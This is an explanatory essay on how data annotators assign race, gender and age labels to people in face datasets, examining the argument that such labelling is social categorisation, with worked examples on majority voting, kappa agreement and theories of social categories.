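# Data annotation as social categorisation: how labelling people's identities builds classifications into AI systems

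## What annotators do when they label a person

Data annotation means attaching labels to images, text or other data used to train or test machine-learning models. Many labels describe objects, as when a requester (the company or research team that orders the work) wants to know which photographs contain a stop sign. Others are identity labels, which place a person in a social category such as a race, gender or age group. The paid annotator who attaches an identity label has usually never met the person and has only a photograph or a few lines of text to go on.

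*Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that data annotation is a form of social categorisation. It describes identity labelling as a very typical annotation task, which requesters often order for the sake of fairness. For example, a team checking whether an image generator draws every chief executive as a white man needs someone to label which men in the pictures are white.

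### One job, from label list to ground truth

*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) describes how workers labelled a public collection of 108,501 face photographs by race, gender and age. Kärkkäinen and Joo first set the list of labels that annotators could choose from, which included seven races adapted from US census categories. They took most of the photographs from the picture-sharing site Flickr and had three workers label each face on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. If at least two workers gave the same answer, it became the ground truth, meaning the label that engineers treat as correct. If all three differed, three new workers labelled the face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded it if those workers could not agree either.

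Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. In training, a program gives the model a face, compares the output with the ground-truth label and adjusts the model to bring the two closer, repeating this many thousands of times. After a first round, they ran the model on the photographs again and checked by hand the labels that differed from its predictions. The finished labels are also used to score classifiers, so a race classifier with 90% accuracy on such a collection matches the annotators' merged answer nine times in ten.

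Commercial annotation works in a similar way. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) describes firms that give their labellers a ready-made list of races, monitor how consistently they apply it, and retrain them for particular tasks. The firms settle most remaining disagreements by majority vote, and each picture ends up with one label however many people looked at it.

Annotators label people quickly. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* describes a 2020 job in which Mechanical Turk workers labelled 13,000 images for eight attributes, such as gender, age and skin colour. Five workers judged each attribute of each image, for a total of 520,000 judgements, and the job took about ten hours. Workers earned 1.2 cents a judgement, or 10 to 15 dollars an hour, which implies that they spent roughly three or four seconds on each.

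Suppose that a requester wants race labels for a set of sports portraits, and that one portrait shows a Balochi sportsman. The Baloch are a people whose homeland runs across Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan. The available labels are White, Black, East Asian and South Asian, and annotators must pick the one that fits best. The first annotator picks South Asian, the second White and the third South Asian, so he is recorded as a South Asian man.

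The sportsman is an invented example of a real difficulty. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, found that this four-way scheme had become common in face datasets for fairness research. They tested it on photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, drawn partly from lists of sportspeople and other public figures, and the 27 Balochi faces were the hardest to classify.

Suppose 60% of all available annotators would label him South Asian and 40% would label him White. If the dataset uses the majority label from three annotators drawn at random, it will record him as South Asian about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648) and as White the other 35%. In 72% of draws one of the three disagrees, but the merged label looks the same as if all three had agreed. Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Whose Ground Truth?*, warn that this kind of merging can shut out the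 views of minority annotators. It also assumes that every item has exactly one correct label, which as few as three annotators can find. Smart and colleagues regard this assumption as a myth.

### Three sources of an identity label

An identity label can come from three sources. People can state their own category, which is self-identification. Someone else can assign a category by looking at them, which gives their perceived identity. Or a model can predict a category from their photograph.

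How a man identifies himself, how annotators label him and what a classifier returns can all differ. If asked, he might answer "Baloch", which is not on the list of categories. If told to choose from the list, he might tick South Asian or White, or leave the question blank. Two of three annotators might label him South Asian. A classifier might assign 48% to White, 45% to South Asian and the rest to other categories, and so return White.

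How often observers' perceptions match people's self-identification depends on the group. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* cites figures from a US health survey in which observers matched the self-identified race of 98% of White participants and 96% of Black participants, but only 35% of Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander participants. According to *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*, about 47% of the US veterans who called themselves Asian or Pacific Islander appeared as White in observers' records. The groups that observers often misclassify are small, so an average over everyone hides these errors and is a poor guide to how annotators will label a Balochi face.

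Observers also disagree with one another about the same person. Gera and Pierson (2024), in *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, tracked drivers across police traffic stops in Arizona, Colorado and Texas, where officers record race as they perceive it. Of the roughly 805,000 drivers stopped more than once, 9% were recorded as different races at different stops, most of them as white at one and Hispanic at another. These officers saw the driver in person, so they had more information than an annotator who sees a cropped photograph for a few seconds.

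A model's prediction is more like the observer's answer than the man's own answer. A classifier that learned from annotators' labels can at best reproduce what annotators would have chosen, so *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) describes such classifiers as predicting perceived, not identified, gender and race. Classifiers can still disagree with any particular observer and with each other. Khan and Fu trained four classifiers on four datasets with nominally the same four races, and the predictions agreed almost perfectly on Korean faces and very poorly on Balochi ones. Predictions also depend on which races a model can choose from. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025) explains that the FairFace model comes in a four-race version and a seven-race version, and gives a probability for each race. Only the seven-race version includes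 Middle Eastern, so the sportsman's predicted race could change with the version even if the photograph stayed the same.

Self-identification is often the best of the three sources, but it shouldn't simply be treated as the truth, because it is an answer that a person gives to a particular asker for a particular purpose. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian test set for face recognition, uses the race that politicians declared when they registered, and cautions that electoral quotas and public funding may affect those declarations. Which source to prefer depends on the question. A study of how people describe themselves needs their own words, but a study of how police treat them needs the officer's perception, because that is what the officer acts on.

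### Agreement, and what it leaves open

Requesters seldom have the person's own answer, so they check annotators against one another. The raw share of items on which two annotators agree is misleading, because people who answer at random will agree some of the time. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

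Suppose two annotators sort 100 portraits into "White" and "not White". Each answers "White" half the time, and they agree on 80 portraits. If they answered at random, they would agree on about 50, with both saying "White" on about 25 and both saying "not White" on about 25. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Chance agreement depends on how lopsided the answers are. If both annotators say "White" 90% of the time, they will agree by chance on 82% of portraits (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa slightly below zero. In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), two trained annotators judged whether texts were relevant to various social distinctions. Their agreement was nearly the same for sexuality (93.6%) and skin tone (93.4%), but the kappas were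 0.871 and 0.725. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 50% for sexuality and 76% for skin tone.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups. Khan and Fu used Fleiss' kappa on their four classifiers and got 0.96 for the Korean faces and 0.35 for the Balochi ones. By a widely used rule of thumb, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement and higher values as "almost perfect".

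None of this shows that a label is true, because kappa measures only how far annotators agree with each other. If all the annotators had learned to label Balochi men as White, they would agree perfectly, and the sportsman could still say that he isn't White. Annotators can also agree perfectly when there is no real person to label. *SynPAIN* (2025), a set of computer-generated faces, had two annotators label the gender and age of each face. Their kappa was 1.00, and their labels always matched the dataset's own. Since the faces belong to nobody, this agreement shows that the annotators share a view of how men and women look, not that they identified anyone's gender correctly.

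Requesters can also raise agreement without learning anything more about the people being labelled. They can retrain labellers until they are consistent, or discard faces that split the vote, as FairFace does, which removes the people whom the categories fit worst. They can also change the categories. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, asked 19 people to sort faces by race. These raters were 89% to 97% accurate on White, Black and Asian faces but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones, and the FairFace classifier was also weak on some of these groups. The team merged the last three groups into "Others". This made the measurements steadier, but it would record the Balochi sportsman only as not White, Black or Asian.

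Labels are of little use as a measurement if annotators cannot agree on them, and high agreement shows that annotators apply some common rule. An outside check, such as the comparison with people's own answers in the health survey, is needed to tell whether that rule tracks what the requester cares about.

### What the labels are for

The most direct use of these labels is to train face classifiers, which marketing firms and social scientists use to estimate the make-up of a crowd or of a website's users.

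Identity labels also help to balance datasets. Kärkkäinen and Joo built FairFace because earlier collections consisted mostly of white faces, and models trained on them did worse on everyone else. They labelled 7,125 randomly chosen faces to estimate the racial make-up of each country's photographs, then adjusted how many they drew from each country. They needed the race labels to know when they had enough white faces, at which point they stopped collecting from the United States and Europe.

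Auditing, the third use, means testing a finished system for bias. An auditor may compare a system's error rates across groups, or count who appears in its output. Wei and colleagues took the second approach with 56,000 faces from eight image generators, and found that most of the generators over-represented white people. They used the FairFace classifier instead of human annotators, so judgements that Mechanical Turk workers made by 2019 helped to decide which generated faces counted as white in a 2026 audit. Researchers who try to correct such a bias also have to measure it. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) varies the race and gender of each person in a generated group picture, and measures the diversity within the picture to check whether the method worked.

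General-purpose models now also do annotators' work. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sort generated portraits by apparent race and told it to choose "EXACTLY ONE category" from White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino and Other. On a sample of 300, two human members of the team agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.786, and with Gemini at 0.715 on average. Agreement on the Hispanic category was much lower, at 0.463, partly because Gemini tended to label portraits Hispanic that the humans labelled White. The team accepts that race has no possible ground truth in this task, especially for people who do not exist, but uses the categories because they matter politically and socially in the United States.

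Annotators sort strangers into categories that someone else chose, and models then repeat that sorting at scale. Do the resulting systems record who people are, or do they fix in place one society's way of classifying them?

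## The argument that annotation is social categorisation

Smart and colleagues warn that such systems risk fixing one way of classifying people in place. *Discipline and Label* is a theoretical paper that synthesises earlier studies of annotation work and interprets them with ideas from the history of psychology and the sociology of social categories. They call the approach a genealogy, which in philosophy means explaining a practice through its origins and the people behind it. They collected no labels and interviewed no annotators, so the strength of their argument depends on the studies they cite and the reasoning that connects them.

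### Four premises and a conclusion

Smart and colleagues spread the argument over several sections and do not number its steps. With numbers that are not theirs, it runs as follows:

1. Labelling a person is social categorisation: the annotator judges that the person belongs to a socially recognised kind of people.
2. Others impose the categories. Neither the annotator nor the person in the data chooses them.
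3. Models automate the judgement and extend it to people whom no annotator has seen.
4. The systems hold the categories still, although in life the categories keep changing.

They conclude that data annotation is algorithmically mediated social categorisation, and that it risks entrenching outdated categories.

The paper supports its claim that labelling a person is social categorisation mainly by defining social categorisation as a set of processes by which people judge how things belong to categories or represent concepts. Deciding whether a man in a portrait is South Asian plainly fits this definition, but so do many other judgements.

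The evidence that others impose the categories comes largely from fieldwork. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two image annotation companies. Drawing on this work, Smart and colleagues write that annotators seldom have a way to question a label, and that whoever pays for the project decides what the labels mean. They add that technologists in rich Western countries typically write the instructions, and for legal and policy reasons take race and gender categories from official forms. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The data-production dispositif* gives the example of requesters who tell workers to identify "female" and "male" faces, so the workers must guess each person's gender from two options. Fieldwork at two companies can show how imposition works, but not how common it is across the industry.

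The claim that models automate the judgement comes close to describing how engineers train a classifier. Smart and colleagues add that a fairly small group supplies the labels, which the model then applies to a much larger population, possibly in several societies. One problem that can arise is what Engelmann and Nissenbaum call conceptual overfitting, in which developers force a complex concept onto data that cannot represent it because doing so makes a model easier to build. A classifier that returns a race for every photograph may therefore look as if it has discovered something in the face, when it has only learned to assign faces to the listed categories.

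Smart and colleagues offer the least evidence for the idea that AI systems stop categories from changing. They rely on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who held that people take up the classifications available to them and change those classifications in the process, and on the political scientist James Scott, who compared official categories to maps that leave out most of the territory. In Scott's example, a timber company with a map of its forest will use its power to make the forest more like the map. Smart and colleagues expect technology firms to do the same with their models, but they report no case of a category that stopped changing because a model used it. They say only that annotation "risks" this outcome, which fairly describes what they have shown.

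The first three premises could be true and the fourth false. For example, a company could impose a list of races, automate it, and then replace the list and retrain the model every year.

### Four judges of one portrait

People sorted strangers into categories long before computers, so anything new about annotation must come from its being "algorithmically mediated". Suppose that a passer-by notices the Balochi sportsman's portrait on a poster, and that a census enumerator, an annotator and a classifier judge the same portrait.

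| Judge | Who sets the options? | Can he object? | How long does the judgement last? | How many people does it reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Nobody in particular; the passer-by's culture and experience | Yes, if they meet | Perhaps a few seconds | The people this passer-by notices |
| Census enumerator | The government | Sometimes, on the doorstep | Until the next census, and longer in archives | The households on one round |
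| Annotator | The requester | No, since he rarely knows of it | As long as anyone keeps a copy of the dataset | The people in one batch of images |
| Classifier | The requester, through the training labels | Only if he finds out | As long as anyone uses the model | Anyone whose photograph a user submits |

The passer-by has the most freedom in categorising someone. According to *Who Differentiates by Skin Color?*, a study of status and skin colour in Chile, people who meet strangers use whatever cues their culture and experience have taught them are relevant. The passer-by could think of the person as "Pakistani", "foreign" or "athlete", or not categorise them.

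The enumerator is much more like an annotator. PRB's *Changing Race and Ethnicity Questions on the U.S. Census Form* lists the nine options for the 1920 census, which included "Mulatto", "Hindu" and "Other". Enumerators decided most classifications by observation through 1950. An enumerator in 1920 might have recorded the sportsman as "Hindu", which covered Asian Indians of any religion, but the U.S. Census Bureau's timeline shows that the category was no longer on the list by 1950. The bureau's *1970 Census Instructions to Enumerators* describe a form that people filled in themselves, although enumerators could still fill in blanks by observation. Governments were therefore imposing categories on people and keeping the results well before anyone trained a classifier.

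Annotation puts more distance between the person being classified and those classifying him. The requester picks the options and a stranger, perhaps on another continent, applies them. The sportsman takes part in neither step, whereas a man answering a census at his door could at least argue with the enumerator.

A classifier extends the categorisation to images that no worker has looked at, as when the FairFace model sorted all of Wei and colleagues' generated faces. Crooked Timber's *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023) compares machine learning with the paperwork of older bureaucracies and finds that both make it easier to sort people and things at scale. With machine learning, however, the humans disappear behind "an algorithmic curtain", and outsiders find the workings much harder to see.

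Smart and colleagues also call annotation itself "automated", which is too loose. A person still looks at each portrait, and automation begins when someone trains a model on the answers. The classifier is also not always the most harmful of the four judges. A landlord who passes the sportsman in the street can refuse him a flat that afternoon, while a label in a training file affects him only when somebody acts on a model's output.

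### The parallel with laboratory psychology

Smart and colleagues compare annotation with psychology experiments. When psychologists moved their experiments onto computers, they could show every participant the same thing and time each response precisely, but this reduced ecological validity, which is how closely a task resembles life outside the laboratory. In the Stroop task, for example, the participant may see the word "red" in green ink and must name the colour of the ink. People rarely do anything like this in daily life, but psychologists use the task to study abilities that matter for reading.

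The participants have also come from a narrow group. Critics describe them as WEIRD, meaning from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,293 samples of participants in five British psychology journals from 2021 to 2023 and found that 67.6% came from Western countries and only 8.7% from Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. *Psychology's WEIRD Problems* (Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs), the main source for this part of the argument, extends the criticism to method. It argues that most experiments take the form of a school test, in which the researcher sets a problem and the participant dutifully solves it. Psychologists then often treat the results as true of people in general.

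Annotation has the same features. A requester sets an artificial question, a worker answers it in seconds, and the requester may grade the worker against existing answers. A model then applies the pattern to everyone. Smart and colleagues connect both practices to the problem of induction, David Hume's question of what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. To generalise from a few annotators, a requester must assume that other people would sort the same faces the same way, which is often in doubt.

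Recent evidence supports that doubt. *P1SCO* (2026) collected more than 28,000 labels of social interactions in online text and found that an annotator's gender, age, politics, nationality and personality all helped predict the label. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) likewise criticise the assumption that a standard procedure produces an objective dataset no matter who the annotators are. The two fields now also recruit in similar places, since 36.6% of the samples that Petrutiu and colleagues examined came from crowdsourcing platforms.

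But a psychologist studies the participants, while a requester studies the portraits and uses the annotators as instruments. Differences between participants' responses may therefore teach the psychologist something about people, whereas the requester usually discards differences between annotators by taking a majority vote. The samples may also be narrow in the opposite way, because many annotators live outside WEIRD countries and label material from inside them. Smart and colleagues call this possibility "inverse WEIRD".

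The criticism is also harder to answer for annotation than for psychology. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that many experiments are not meant to generalise to the real world, because they test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory. Requesters cannot use this defence when they train a face classifier, because they want it to work on new photographs.

A contrived task can still produce results that generalise very well. Smart and colleagues themselves give the example of Fitts's law, which relates the speed of a movement to its accuracy. Paul Fitts derived it in 1954 from people doing simple, repetitive tasks, such as tapping metal plates with a stylus, and later research has confirmed it. In 1999, Craig Anderson and colleagues compared laboratory and field research on 38 topics and found a lot of agreement, according to the Association for Psychological Science's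 *Great Results in the Psych Lab*.

So it isn't enough to object that annotation is artificial, because the labels may still match something outside the task. How well racial labels match depends on the group. In the US health survey, observers' classifications matched people's own answers far more often for White participants than for Pacific Islander participants.

### A traffic light, a tumour, a rude sentence and a face

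Smart and colleagues write that annotation is a form of social categorisation "regardless of how it is implemented or how resulting annotations are used". Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that *much* annotation is social categorisation, and say that their analysis focuses on tasks where annotators apply social categories to people. Four tasks help to separate these claims.

The first example is an annotator drawing a box around a traffic light. The category is social in a weak sense, because people invented traffic lights and agreed on what to call them. But the label does not put anyone in a group, and a traffic light does not behave differently because of it. If annotators disagree about whether the box should include the pole, better instructions will settle the matter. Smart and colleagues' definition includes this task because it covers sorting any entity into any category. On that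 reading, the strong claim is true but uninteresting, because it would apply equally to sorting screws.

When a radiologist marks a tumour on a scan, the label is about a person and could matter enormously to them. Radiologists can disagree, and Smart and colleagues cite researchers who want datasets to preserve such disagreement even in medicine. But a biopsy can often show who was right, whereas no comparable test could show that the sportsman is South Asian. A diagnosis can bring someone into a social group, such as cancer patients, but marking an anonymous scan does not do this by itself.

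A rude sentence is a harder case. The annotator labels the words, not their author, but often cannot judge the words without some idea of who wrote them. The same slur may be an insult from a stranger and a friendly greeting within the group it refers to. Smart and colleagues describe work by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which annotators rated Black American English as more toxic than other English, a bias that disappeared when the annotators learned that a text resembled that dialect. They note that the annotators may have understood the text better, or may just have wanted to avoid looking racist. Either way, a judgement about the author's group affected the label, although the dataset records only "toxic" or "not toxic".

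With a face and a list of races, the social category is itself the answer, and the claim holds in full.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, offer a different general account, which fits all four tasks. They argue that annotation is a form of measurement, in which a team defines a concept, designs a way to measure it, applies this to the data and checks the results. They identify five sources of problems. An annotator may ignore the instructions, the instructions may be unclear, the data may contain too little information (as in a blurry scan), the answer may depend on the annotator's values (as it often does for a rude sentence), or the annotator may be the wrong kind of person for the task.

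This account describes annotation as a whole better and makes it easier to see why labelling tasks differ. It does not refute the narrower claim about people, because an annotator can measure how others perceive a man's race and categorise him in the same act. Harvey and colleagues themselves cite *Discipline and Label* for the point that annotations can reinforce social hierarchies.

The words "regardless of how it is implemented" also need care, because changing the question can change the label. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) showed this with 2,000 items in each of four settings: clothes under a dress code, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. For each item, 20 people answered factual questions, such as whether the dog was large, without seeing any rule. Another 20 saw the rule and judged whether the item broke it. The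 factual answers implied more violations than the second group found, by less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Models trained on the factual answers then found too many violations.

None of these tasks involved identity labels, but the result suggests that "Is this man South Asian?" and "Should this man count towards our South Asian quota?" might receive different answers. How a task is implemented can therefore affect which category a person is put in. Smart and colleagues would probably agree, since they devote a section to the influence of task design. The most charitable reading of their sentence is that no design eliminates judgement.

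The argument holds in a narrower form. When annotators place a person in a category that society recognises, they perform social categorisation, whether they work for a university or a marketplace and whether the label is used for an advertisement or a fairness audit. Some other labels, such as toxicity, depend on social categorisation without recording it, while labels for traffic lights don't involve it at all. The purpose of a label does not change the kind of judgement the annotator made, but it greatly affects what happens to people afterwards.

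### Does the annotator only report a perception?

A defender of annotation could accept all this and still think the argument overstated. An annotator who selects "South Asian", the defender might say, reports only that the sportsman looks South Asian to them. This gives him no new status and takes nothing from him, just as a witness who tells the police that a man looked about forty does not make him forty. Many requesters also want labels of perceived race, since discrimination often depends on how people look to others.

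Part of a likely reply is that perception is less neutral than this suggests. In *Looking the Part*, Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011) showed participants faces that ranged in 13 steps from White to Black, with either a businessperson's or a janitor's clothes, and had them press a key for "White" or "Black". Participants chose "Black" more often when the same face appeared with janitor's clothes than with business clothes, and the effect grew as the face became more ambiguous. In a second experiment, participants answered by moving a mouse. Even when they chose "White" for a face with janitor's clothes, they tended to swerve slightly towards "Black" on the way.

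The effect was small. For a face midway along the scale, the janitor's clothes raised the odds of the answer "Black" by about a fifth, and the face itself mattered far more. The finding is also a weak reply to the defender, because people whose perception is biased are still reporting what they perceive.

A better argument is that annotators can only choose from the answers they are given. An annotator may look at the portrait and think "Iranian, perhaps", or have no idea. If the list has four races and no option for "can't tell", the data can't record either response. Smart and colleagues add that workers under economic pressure guess which answers the requester wants. A label may therefore record such a guess rather than the sincere impression of the man that the defender assumes.

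Smart and colleagues' strongest reply is that requesters have the authority to define the categories, and that this authority passes to the outputs of the trained model. One annotator's "he looks South Asian to me" becomes part of a two-to-one majority, then an entry under "race", then the ground truth against which engineers score a classifier. The final data don't record that the label was based on how he looked to somebody. The defender is right that a single annotator confers very little, but the process as a whole can still give the label an authority that no annotator claimed for it.

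The objection therefore counts against the conclusion that annotation entrenches categories, but not against the first premise. Judging that a man belongs to a group is social categorisation even if nothing follows from it, as when a passer-by does it silently. But annotation entrenches categories only if someone treats the labels as more than impressions. Requesters could weaken the conclusion further by publishing every vote and calling the column "perceived race, chosen from four options". Whether this would be enough depends on whether being taken for South Asian is only evidence that the sportsman is South Asian or is part of what it means to be South Asian, and philosophers disagree about that.

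## What a social category is

Whether the Balochi sportsman is South Asian, or only looks South Asian to two annotators out of three, depends on what sort of thing "South Asian" is. Smart and colleagues don't settle this. They take from Ian Hacking the idea that categories change, cite the philosopher Sally Haslanger mainly on the social position of the annotators, and quote the linguist George Lakoff on how basic categorisation is to thought. These thinkers disagree about what a category is, and so about what would make an identity label wrong. A requester can check labels only if some could be wrong, so it matters what the label on the portrait describes under each theory, and what would make it a mistake.

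### Categories in the annotator's head

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel began by studying how people judge the lengths of lines. Tajfel and Wilkes (1963) showed participants a series of lines (eight, according to Foroni and Rothbart, 2011). Some participants saw the letter A with the four shorter lines and B with the four longer ones, while others saw letters unrelated to length or no letters. When the letters matched length, participants judged the two classes to be further apart in length than they did without letters. Unrelated letters had no such effect. Psychologists call this exaggerated difference accentuation, and *On the Role of Familiarity with Units of Measurement in Categorical Accentuation* found it again with Belgian and American participants who gave their estimates in inches or centimetres.

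Tajfel thought stereotypes worked the same way. On this view, a category is a grouping that a perceiver imposes on things that vary by degrees, and the label "South Asian" affects how an annotator judges a portrait as the letter B affected how people judged a line. Tajfel's theory offers no way to test whether the label is correct, but it predicts that an annotator who has just ticked "South Asian" will rate the man's skin as closer to that of other faces with the same label than it is. With lines, this error can be checked with a ruler. A requester who asks one worker for both race and skin tone should expect a similar error, so it would be better to ask for skin tone first.

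John Turner, who worked with Tajfel, asked when people see a collection of individuals as a group at all. According to the self-categorisation theory that Turner and four colleagues set out in *Rediscovering the Social Group* (1987), they do so when the differences between the groups look large beside the differences within them. Turner expressed this as a ratio:

meta-contrast ratio = average difference between members and non-members / average difference among members

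For simplicity, suppose an annotator places five portraits on a single scale of appearance. A sportsman is at 5, two White men are at 1 and 2, and two Bengali men are at 7 and 8. A group's ratio is the average difference between its members and the other men, divided by the average difference among its members. The ratio is 2.58 if the annotator groups the sportsman with the Bengali men and 1.81 if the annotator groups him with the White men, so he looks South Asian. In another batch, he is still at 5, but the White men are at 3 and 4 and the Bengali men are at 9 and 10. The ratios become 1.35 and 4.13, and the same face looks White.

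Turner adds that the perceiver must also be ready to use the category, and that people's behaviour must fit what the perceiver expects of the group. A category is then a way of seeing some people as alike, in contrast to others, in a particular setting. Turner also applied this to how people see themselves. The sportsman might think of himself as Baloch at a family wedding and as Pakistani at an international match. A label records the contrast that stood out in one batch. On this theory, no fact about a person's category holds across all settings, so a label can be applied carelessly but can't be wrong about such a fact. The annotator has less freedom than Turner's perceivers, because the requester has already chosen the available contrasts.

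Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s changed how psychologists think about category membership. Rosch asked people how good an example of a category various things were, and they readily rated a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Members of many categories resemble one another in overlapping ways without one feature common to all of them, and the best examples, or prototypes, share the most features with the others. Lakoff built on this in *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987) with the example of "mother". The same woman usually supplies the egg, gives birth to the child and raises it. When three different women do these things, people can argue indefinitely about which is the real mother.

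Race may work like this, with looks, ancestry, birthplace, language and self-description usually indicating the same category. They diverge for the sportsman, who may carry a Pakistani passport but speak Balochi, an Iranian language. On the prototype view, "South Asian" means he is closer to the annotator's idea of a typical South Asian man than to the other prototypes on the list. The label is wrong if the annotator misjudged the resemblance or has an unusual prototype.

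Something can be a less typical member of a category without being less of a member. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although nobody thinks that 447 is less odd. Lakoff made the same distinction, noting that a penguin is a poor example of a bird but is still a bird. The evidence therefore doesn't quite support the common conclusion that membership comes in degrees, so that the sportsman might be 60% South Asian. Similarly, a classifier's score of 45% for South Asian estimates how likely the annotators' label was to be "South Asian", not how South Asian the man is.

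Typicality can matter even when nobody disputes the category. Ellis Monk, who co-wrote *Discipline and Label*, argues this in *Inequality without Groups* (2022), inspired by research on colorism, the unequal treatment of people by skin tone. Two men whom everyone calls Black may be treated quite differently if one has much darker skin. Monk wants researchers to look beyond membership to subcategories, the cues that suggest a category, and how typical a person seems. He also criticises them for adopting government-defined categories without question. For Monk, "South Asian" could be correct and still leave out whatever determines how people treat the man. An auditor whose data contain only such labels cannot find that kind of inequality, however accurate the labels are.

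### What perceivers do when they see a face

These theories all imply that a perceiver contributes something to the category. The clothing experiments by Freeman and colleagues support this, though more weakly than their fame suggests. They used computer-generated faces and small groups of mostly white American undergraduates, 34 in the first experiment and 21 in the second. Dressing a face midway between white and Black in a janitor's clothes had a small effect in both experiments (p-values of roughly 0.04 and 0.02). The effect was a little larger in the second, where the clothes raised the odds of the answer "Black" by about 30%. Participants called the most ambiguous faces "Black" 60% to 70% of the time whatever the clothes, which suggests that they tended to assign mixed faces to the lower-status group. Freeman and colleagues concede that something other than status, such as stereotypes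 about who does dirty work, could explain the effect of clothes.

How a face is categorised also depends on who is looking. *The Development of White-Asian Categorization* found that White adults rated faces as somewhat more Asian than Asian adults did, though the samples were again small.

Penner and Saperstein (2008), in *How Social Status Shapes Race*, looked for an effect of status outside the laboratory. They used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed the same Americans since 1979. In 17 rounds of the survey, interviewers recorded each respondent as white, black or other. More than 20% of the 12,686 respondents changed race in these records at least once. Penner and Saperstein concluded that a person's social position partly determines both how others see their race and which race they report.

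Saperstein and Penner (2012) developed this in a longer study of the same survey. Among people whom interviewers had put in the same category the year before, those who had experienced long-term unemployment had about 38% higher odds of being labelled "black" and about 25% lower odds of being labelled "white". For poverty, the odds were 42% higher and 31% lower, respectively.

Critics disputed both parts of the claim. Richard Alba, Scarlett Lindeman and Noura Insolera replied, according to Russell Sage Foundation's *Former Visiting Scholars Saperstein and Alba in American Journal of Sociology*, that non-Hispanic whites and blacks "exhibit very little fluidity". The survey data support this. *Still Searching for a True Race?*, Saperstein and Penner's 2016 answer to the critics, reports at least one discrepant label for 87% of respondents who gave a Hispanic origin in 1979, compared with 8%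 of the rest. Interviewers had no "Hispanic" option, so many of these people did not fit any category. Saperstein and Penner doubt that a better list would have solved this, since each list makes different people ambiguous.

The more damaging criticism was that simple recording errors could produce the supposed effect of status. Gullickson's *Racial Fluidity, Social Status, and Measurement Error* explains how with a simulation of 10,000 people whose race never changes. A tenth of them belong to a disadvantaged group with 20% unemployment, while everyone else has 10%. The simulation flips 1% of the race records at random in each of two years. The people who then appear to move out of the disadvantaged group are nearly a random sample of everyone, so about 11% of them are unemployed, against 20% of those who stay. As a result, unemployment appears to raise the odds of the disadvantaged label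 by about half. When Gullickson compared each person only with themselves at another time, the false effect averaged almost exactly zero.

Saperstein and Penner ran a similar test 1,000 times on the real survey. For people's own answers, random error produced only about half of the apparent effect of unemployment, which is decent evidence that error doesn't explain all of it. For the interviewers' labels, error could explain the whole effect, at least for the label "black", where error alone produced a coefficient of 0.33 and the real one was 0.32. When they compared each respondent only with himself or herself at other times, the coefficient for unemployment and the label "white" shrank from −0.027 to −0.002, and the one for poverty changed sign. They reply that these models have too little statistical power, and that 28 of 32 estimates for unemployment, across both kinds of label and several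 subgroups, are still in the direction they predicted.

Hannon and DeFina (2016), in *Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?*, tested whether incarceration changed how interviewers classified the race of the 620 respondents who had ever been in prison or jail. Interviewers recorded 61 of them as white less often during incarceration than before it, and 61 as white more often. Saperstein and Penner replied that another survey does link arrest to later being labelled "black", even when each man is compared only with himself, and that the clothing experiment is their strongest causal evidence.

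So the interviewer studies give little support to the idea that losing a job makes strangers see a person as black. They do give good evidence that observers choosing from a short list of categories classify the same person differently from year to year, and that this happens mostly to people whom the list fits badly, such as the Balochi sportsman. People also change how they identify themselves. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* cites an analysis in which 6.1% of US census respondents, about 9.8 million people, gave a different race in 2010 than in 2000.

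Gullickson concludes from the dispute that, because race is socially constructed, the only possible error is a slip, where the record differs from the answer the person meant to give at that moment. That would make every sincere identity label correct. But this conclusion doesn't follow from social construction. Money is socially constructed, and a shopkeeper who sincerely accepts a forged banknote has still made a mistake. Whether race is like money in this respect depends on what the category consists of outside the observer's head.

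### Categories between people

In *Social Identity* (1996), the sociologist Richard Jenkins argues that every social identity comes from both how people identify themselves and how others categorise them. The two do not contribute equally, because some people have the power to impose their categorisations on others. Jenkins distinguishes a group, whose members recognise one another, from a category, which outsiders can define without the members knowing that it exists. He also distinguishes the name of an identity from what bearing it means in practice. For example, two people can both be called "unemployed" and live quite different lives under that name.

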